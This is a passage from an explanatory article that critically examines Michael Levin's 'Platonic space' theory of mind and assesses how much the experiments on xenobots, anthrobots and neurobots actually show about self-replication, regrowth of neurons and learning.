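Levin nevertheless cites the sorting study as a case of mind appearing in a very simple medium. He explains such cases by appealing to Platonic space, which *Symposium on the Platonic Space* (Levin, 2025) describes as a structured, non-physical space of patterns. It holds the properties of mathematical objects and perhaps also more active patterns, which appear in living things as anatomy and behaviour. Levin introduced the idea on his blog in *Platonic space* (2025), where he called his thoughts speculative and "very much in flux".

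In *A short argument on Platonic Space*, Levin (2026) sets out his reasoning in steps so that readers can say where they disagree. He begins with the claim that some facts are not physical. His example is the number *e*, the base of natural logarithms, which is about 2.718. No experiment established that value, and different physical constants at the Big Bang would not have changed it. He argues that mathematicians discover such facts rather than choose them, because anyone who starts from a few minimal assumptions about sets will eventually arrive at the same *e*. He adds that these facts matter to physics, biology and computing, and that evolution can exploit them without spending resources to get them.

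A conventional mathematical Platonist could accept all of that. In the 2026 article in *Philosophies*, Levin adds three hypotheses that most such Platonists would not. The first is that the patterns form a spectrum from static truths to active patterns, some of which are kinds of minds. The second is that a mind is related to its body as mathematical facts are related to physics. The third is that machines benefit from these patterns as living things do. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, he even suggests that mathematics is the behaviour of a certain kind of being.

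Levin's research programme has three main parts. He wants to measure the "free lunch", meaning any form or ability a system shows beyond what evolution or an engineer put into it. He also wants to classify the patterns and learn which physical structures attract which patterns, so that engineers can predict what sort of mind a new structure will host. New organisms such as xenobots raise the question of where forms come from when selection did not shape them. But in Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation with David Resnik 1*, Levin tells Resnik, a philosopher, that he expects the hard evidence to come from tiny computer models.

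### Where physics may be enough

In a September 2026 post quoted by Quanta Magazine, Levin wrote that, of all his unpopular positions, this one had "by far generated the most pushback". One difficulty is the step from non-physical facts to non-physical causes. Philosophers who believe in abstract mathematical objects usually hold that such objects cause nothing. Marc Lange, a philosopher of science, gives the example of a mother who cannot share 23 strawberries equally among three children. Arithmetic explains why she fails, but Lange argues that the explanation isn't causal.

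Levin answers with two definitions of a cause. Under the first, A causes B if A is the most insightful explanation of why B happened rather than something else. The arithmetic then counts as a cause of the mother's failure, but a physicalist can agree that it belongs in the best explanation. Under the second, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, A causes B if altering A would have altered B. Levin thinks his patterns satisfy both. It is hard to see how they satisfy the second, because he considers mathematical facts non-physical on the grounds that nothing in physics could alter them.

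Ordinary physical constraints may also explain much of what Levin attributes to patterns. A floating soap bubble is round because surface tension pulls the film into the smallest area that can enclose its volume, which is a sphere. A sphere would also be the smallest surface for an ice cube's volume, but surface tension cannot reshape ice, so whether the geometric fact affects an object's shape depends on physics. D'Arcy Thompson similarly explained many biological forms in *On Growth and Form* in 1917.

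Levin replies that anyone who keeps asking why will eventually arrive at mathematics. This is true of the bubble, but the theorem about spheres is a static truth with no goals, and it doesn't suggest that other patterns have goals. Levin answers that nobody should assume mathematics covers the whole space of patterns, and that the question can be tested.

Some scientists prefer to say that such regularities simply hold in the physical world. Levin admits to Resnik that he can't disprove this, but he calls it "defeatist and anti-science" because it treats discoveries as a random grab bag of surprises. But scientists can study regularities systematically without placing them outside the physical world, as Mendeleev did when he arranged the chemical elements in a table and used the gaps to predict new ones. Resnik, who is sympathetic and is planning a paper with Levin, similarly suggests in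 the Thoughtforms Life conversation that the patterns could be real and older than any organism and still be part of the world.

Levin's non-physical patterns also raise the problem that Elisabeth of Bohemia put to Descartes in 1643, when she asked how an immaterial soul could move a body. Levin says that mathematics, which is also non-physical, has always affected physical things. But a mind acts in one body at one time, unlike a theorem, which holds everywhere and always. Levin still has to explain why a given pattern enters one embryo and not the one beside it, which he currently lists as a question for research.

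It is unclear whether any result could count against the theory. Levin says that sceptics who look closely enough after an experiment will always find ordinary chemistry at work. If so, no experiment on cells will reveal anything that chemistry leaves for a Platonic pattern to explain. He therefore hopes to find evidence in computer programs, where researchers can count every step and compare what they put in with what they get out. But in the sorting study, the rules, the starting order and the timing of the moves determine every swap, so any surplus is only relative to what the programmers expected. To show that the surplus came from Platonic space, Levin would need to compare the program with one that runs without help from mathematics, and no such program exists.

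### Usefulness and what exists

Levin defends both his talk of cells' goals and his idea of Platonic space by arguing that concepts are tools. He tells Resnik that he can't prove the space has any structure, but finds that assumption more useful than the alternative. His first definition of a cause fits this view, since different observers may find different explanations insightful, which he calls "a feature, not a bug".

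If that were all he claimed, he would be consistent. But on that claim alone, a physicalist who does good work with other tools would not be mistaken, and Levin says that physicalists are mistaken. He cannot see how anyone who believes in mathematics can be a strict physicalist, and he writes that people are patterns and not physical bodies. These are claims about what exists, which usefulness cannot establish. Engineers, for example, still find Newton's gravitational force useful, although physicists since Einstein have had a better account of gravity that does without it.

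Levin also hasn't yet shown that the theory is useful in a way that simpler ideas are not. His favourite comparison is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off by simple rules. Some groups of squares, called gliders, travel across the grid, and people have built a working computer out of them. Levin says that someone who believed only in the squares would never have thought of building one. He is probably right, but the builders only needed to notice that gliders keep their shape and move predictably, not to believe that gliders came from another realm.

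Levin separates his theory of Platonic space from his earlier work. He tells Resnik that the goal-directedness of developing tissue does not by itself require Platonism, and that a more traditional explanation based on set points would be enough. A biologist can therefore reject Platonic space and still accept Levin's account of how flatworms decide where to grow a head.

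## Were xenobots and anthrobots oversold?

Levin cites xenobots and anthrobots as evidence that cells can build working bodies that evolution never selected. Critics say they are familiar kinds of cultured tissue with exciting new names. How fair this criticism is depends on the construct, because the team has used "xenobot" for several quite different things.

### The muscle-driven xenobots of 2020

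The first xenobots did begin on a computer. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that assembled virtual bodies from passive blocks, which stood for skin, and contracting blocks, which stood for heart muscle. The program scored each body by how far it travelled in ten simulated seconds, then replaced the slow ones with altered copies of the fast ones. The researchers ran the program 100 times from different random starts and kept designs that they could build and that still worked with the muscle's timing scrambled.

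The main building material was the animal cap, a patch of tissue at the top of an early frog embryo that turns into skin when cultured alone. The researchers put embryonic heart tissue between two caps and carved the result with forceps and a fine hot wire. Frog embryo skin normally grows cilia, tiny hairs that beat and push water. The team had injected the embryos with RNA that suppresses cilia, so any movement had to come from the muscle pushing against the dish.

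Kriegman and colleagues built six copies of one xenobot design. Over 27 runs of ten minutes each, the copies moved in the direction the simulation predicted. When turned upside down, both the copies and the simulated body travelled much less. This is a good control because it shows that the designed shape mattered and that twitching alone didn't explain the movement. But the experiment tested only one design on one simple task. They also evolved a body with a pouch for carrying objects, but it worked only in simulation.

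### How xenobots made more xenobots

The following year the team replaced the muscle with cilia. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021), the simplest constructs are animal caps that have healed into balls of about 3,000 cells. They swim for 10 to 14 days, until the energy stores from the egg run out.

The researchers placed 12 of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles that stuck together. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop over five days into smaller balls that also swam. No new balls formed in dishes without the original balls, whatever the density of loose cells, so the cells weren't simply clumping by themselves.

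To get another generation, the experimenters moved the offspring to a new dish and added fresh loose cells. From then on, they picked the 12 largest swimmers. Four of the five trials produced one generation of offspring and the fifth produced two. The offspring became fewer and smaller with each generation, until they were too small to swim.

A program then searched for a parent shape that would keep the process going longer. The best one the team could build was a C, whose opening collects loose cells. Three trials with carved C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations, though a fungal infection cut short the two-generation trial. The average rose from 1.2 generations to 3. Eight trials is a small sample, but the gap is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

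However, the C-shaped parents had round offspring, so the computer's design directly helped only the first parents. The runs probably lasted longer because the C-shapes made larger offspring. Kriegman and colleagues found that trials with larger first-generation offspring lasted for more generations.

### Human airway cells and a scratched sheet of neurons

Anthrobots start as single cells from the airways of adult human donors. In *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) grew the cells in a gel for two weeks, and each cell multiplied into a hollow ball with cilia on the inside. They then dissolved the gel and moved the balls to a dish that cells can't stick to. Within about a week the cilia were on the outside and many of the balls could swim.

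Anthrobots are 30 to 500 micrometres across and swim at 5 to 50 micrometres per second. Gumuskaya and colleagues give their lifespan as 45 to 60 days in one passage and four to six weeks in another. About half of the 2,281 balls of cells they examined never moved in three weeks, although most of these had cilia.

The result that attracted the most attention involved damaged nerve tissue. The researchers grew a flat sheet of human neurons, scratched a gap in it, and laid a clump of fused anthrobots across the gap as a bridge. Five of ten bridges kept touching both sides for three days. Neurons grew back under all five of those, about as densely as in the undamaged sheet, while the rest of the scratch stayed open. A piece of agarose, a jelly made from seaweed, had no such effect when the researchers laid it over a scratch for four days.

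The agarose control makes it unlikely that weight or contact alone caused the regrowth, but it doesn't rule out that a clump of some other living cells would have done the same. In *Dishing on biobots like xenobots & anthrobots vs. organoids* (2024), the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler asks whether anthrobots simply secrete growth factors, and whether fluid from a dish of such cells would work as well. Gumuskaya and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which property of the anthrobots is responsible. The experimenters also put the bridges in place themselves, so the anthrobots didn't find the damage and settle there to repair it.

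### Old tissue under a new name?

Developmental biologists, who have studied animal caps for decades, most often complain that xenobots are animal caps. Four members of the team each replied to critics in a separate commentary in *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2022). Douglas Blackiston, who built the frog constructs, agreed that the simplest xenobots are animal caps and that biologists had long known that such tissue can swim. He wrote that he "would not claim to have discovered something new or unexpected" in it.

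He replies that the critics ignore the rest of the work. The team also made muscle-driven bodies, carved shapes and combinations of tissues, and he thinks the advance is the use of known tissues as building materials. This is a fair answer for the 2020 walkers and the C-shaped parents, which nobody would get by leaving an animal cap in a dish, but it doesn't cover the plain balls. Blackiston accepts this too, and thinks an unmodified animal cap should keep its old name.

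Levin's laboratory has not followed that advice. In *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells freed*, Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) made "basal" xenobots by culturing animal caps until they swam, without carving them or adding anything.

Levin counts even these as engineered because, he argues in his commentary, a bioengineer can work by removing constraints as well as by adding genes or materials. Inside an embryo, signals from other cells make this tissue form a flat skin. Without those signals, it forms a swimming ball, which Levin calls a "proto-organism". Natural selection never favoured frog cells for doing that. He invites sceptics to register predictions of what such cells will do next.

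Removing a constraint can be engineering, as when someone opens a dam, but by this standard biologists were already engineering when they first cut out animal caps. The argument justifies the word "engineered" but doesn't show that the balls are new. The invitation to predict is more persuasive, because few people would have guessed that swimming balls of frog skin could gather loose cells into more swimming balls.

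Anthrobots also closely resemble structures that other groups had grown. Gumuskaya and colleagues describe three recent methods for growing balls of human airway cells with outward-facing cilia. They also cite a paper by Deslee and colleagues, who had made such balls from intact pieces of airway lining by 2007. Those groups wanted models of the lung and did not study how the balls travelled. Some of the balls may well have swum, since beating cilia push a floating object along unless their forces cancel out. The 2023 work therefore added a quicker method, a detailed study of movement, and the test on neurons, but the shape was not new.

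Knoepfler suspects that the main difference between an anthrobot and an organoid, a miniature organ grown in a dish, is what its makers intend to do with it. That seems right, but the objection is weaker than it sounds because engineers and lung researchers can reasonably give similar tissue different names for different purposes, as long as neither group presents its name as a discovery.

### "Robots" that "reproduce"

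Knoepfler had already criticised the publicity in *Xenobots* (2021), a post about the 2020 constructs. He compared xenobots to a clump of skin from a biopsy, which is alive but not an organism. He doubted that they could walk, and thought that a cut xenobot was sticking back together rather than healing. He also objected to a video in which the researchers compared xenobots to sheepdogs.

Some of this criticism was too harsh. Knoepfler wrote that the clusters last for "some hours", but the 2020 paper reports days or weeks. A later review, *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, describes tests in which xenobots that were cut halfway through closed the wound within 15 minutes, and all survived. But Sam Kriegman, a member of the team, came close to agreeing with Knoepfler about the significance of the healing, writing in his commentary that it is consistent with a model of sticky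 particles that blindly adhere. As for walking, EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, described the 2020 constructs as blobs that could "scoot" along on twitching "legs".

The wording was bolder in publicity and news coverage than in the journals. The team's papers mostly use the term "reconfigurable organisms", though they also use "biological machines". The University of Vermont called them robots in its headline, *Team builds first living robots*. For the 2021 study, the Wyss Institute added "that can reproduce" to the same headline and quoted a researcher talking about children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren. The design magazine Dezeen then got the science wrong in *Living robots evolve to procreate in “astounding” scientific breakthrough*, since Kriegman and colleagues stress that this kind of replication arose without evolving.

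Blackiston blames the press for much of the exaggeration and says he had his name removed from several articles that misrepresented the work. He admits that he sometimes fell short in explaining it himself. But headlines from the researchers' own institutions had already described xenobots as living robots that reproduce.

Blackiston defends "robot" more firmly. He defines a robot as something people rationally design, from any material, to run by itself and do work they have specified. He points out that engineers have built robots from pinecones and oat seeds. Kriegman similarly holds that parts of animals are not robots until someone combines and shapes them to produce a desired behaviour. The muscle-driven xenobots meet both standards reasonably well, but a plain ball of skin does not meet Kriegman's. Anthrobots are borderline, because the researchers chose conditions that would turn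 the cilia outward but did not design the body.

"Reproduce" is the more misleading word. The loose cells are living frog cells that form a swimming ball whenever anything, including a scientist, brings enough of them together. The parents push the cells together, and everything else in the offspring comes from other frog embryos. Levin accepts that xenobots and engineers make xenobots "by exactly the same process", and argues that evolution relies on the abilities of cells in a similar way. But unlike a frog, a xenobot gives its offspring neither a genome nor anything else of its own. "Kinematic self-replication", the paper's term for copying by movement, is clumsy but much more accurate.

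The promised uses of xenobots included cleaning up pollution and delivering medicines. Kriegman wrote that xenobots "cannot solve any problems at all" yet and that biological robots may never become a viable technology.

### Do xenobots sense, remember or learn?

None of the behaviour reported up to 2023 requires cognition in the ordinary sense. The simulated bodies that led to the C shape had no senses. The program pushed on their surfaces in random directions, and they still swept sticky virtual cells into piles. Kriegman wrote that real xenobots sometimes seem to "decide" to turn around or to "examine" an object, but that bundles of motors without senses do the same when something tips them into a new position.

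Cilia and body shape also explain much of how anthrobots move. Gumuskaya and colleagues tracked 28 moving anthrobots and found that those with cilia concentrated on one side mostly swam in circles, like a boat rowed with one oar. Small balls evenly covered in cilia did not travel, probably because the pushes cancelled out. Knoepfler complained that CNN had described anthrobots as "exploring" their surroundings, but the research paper also uses "explore", to mean covering more of the scratch.

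Some news reports credited xenobots with cognition, and Blackiston replied that "the data do not support these speculations". Levin wrote in the same article that nobody had yet made claims about how much agency biobots have. He had been less careful in the Wyss Institute's *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, where he said the frog cells "use their collective intelligence".

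Levin agrees that the question needs proper tests. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, a guide for bioengineers that he wrote with the psychologist Charles Abramson, calls it essential to start measuring what such constructs can do. The simplest kind of learning to look for is habituation, in which a response fades when a harmless stimulus is repeated. Tired or damaged cells would also respond less, so an experimenter has to show that the response recovers after a rest and, ideally, that it fades faster the second time. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, passes this test. To show learning by association, xenobots that had received two stimuli together would have to behave differently from those that had received them at unrelated times. A test of preference would need to swap the positions of the options and rule out drift, for instance by comparing the xenobots'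 paths with those of a simulated body without senses.

Pai and colleagues later compared gene activity in basal xenobots with that in whole embryos of the same age. After they excluded genes known to be active in embryonic skin, 537 transcripts were more abundant in the xenobots, including some involved in sensing sound and touch. The xenobots also changed how they moved when exposed to vibrations, whereas embryos did not. This is evidence of sensing, which Kriegman had not seen in 2022, but a response to vibration does not show learning.

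The gene results are harder to interpret. Pai and colleagues took their list of skin genes from younger embryos, so the count may include genes that skin normally switches on later. They also report more variation between individual xenobots than between embryos, and suggest that the cells were exploring ways to adapt. But each of their three xenobot samples pooled fifty xenobots, so they measured variation between batches.

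The most direct claim of memory is in a March 2026 preprint, whose abstract appears in Cowing (2026), *Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct*. The researchers briefly exposed basal xenobots to an extract of frog embryo cells or to ATP, which cells use for energy and as a signal. Each substance changed how the xenobots swam without changing how their cilia beat, and each left its own lasting pattern in gene activity and calcium signals.

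Lasting traces of this sort are memories in Levin's sense, but a suntan is the same kind of trace. It is a specific, lasting change in skin that follows a specific exposure and involves changes in gene activity. To demonstrate learning, the researchers would have to show that past exposure changes how xenobots respond to a later event, in a way that depends on what the first exposure signalled.

In 2026 Levin's group also reported "neurobots". According to *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, the researchers placed clumps of young nerve cells inside animal caps during the half hour or so before the tissue closed into a ball. The nerve cells organised themselves into a simple network, and *Scientists Create Novel Organism With Primitive Nervous System*, from Tufts University, says the constructs took on new shapes and behaviours. Levin told ScienceBlog that neurobots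 may be switching on genes that could become useful later, and wondered whether they would develop light-sensing cells if they lived longer than about nine days. He called this a hypothesis. A more ordinary possibility is that young nerve cells switch on many of these genes anyway, since the retina develops from the same tissue as the brain. If neurobots turn out to learn, that would be little evidence about cells without nerves, which are the ones in dispute.

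Other laboratories have confirmed the less surprising findings, often before Levin's team made them. Biologists had watched ciliated frog tissue swim for decades, and several groups have grown balls of airway cells with cilia on the outside. It is less clear whether anyone outside the team has repeated the self-replication or the regrowth of neurons. When Knoepfler searched a medical database in 2024, he found few laboratories working on xenobots. The original evidence consists of eight trials for self-replication and ten bridges for neuron regrowth. Astonishing Labs, a company that Levin co-founded, partly funded the anthrobot study.
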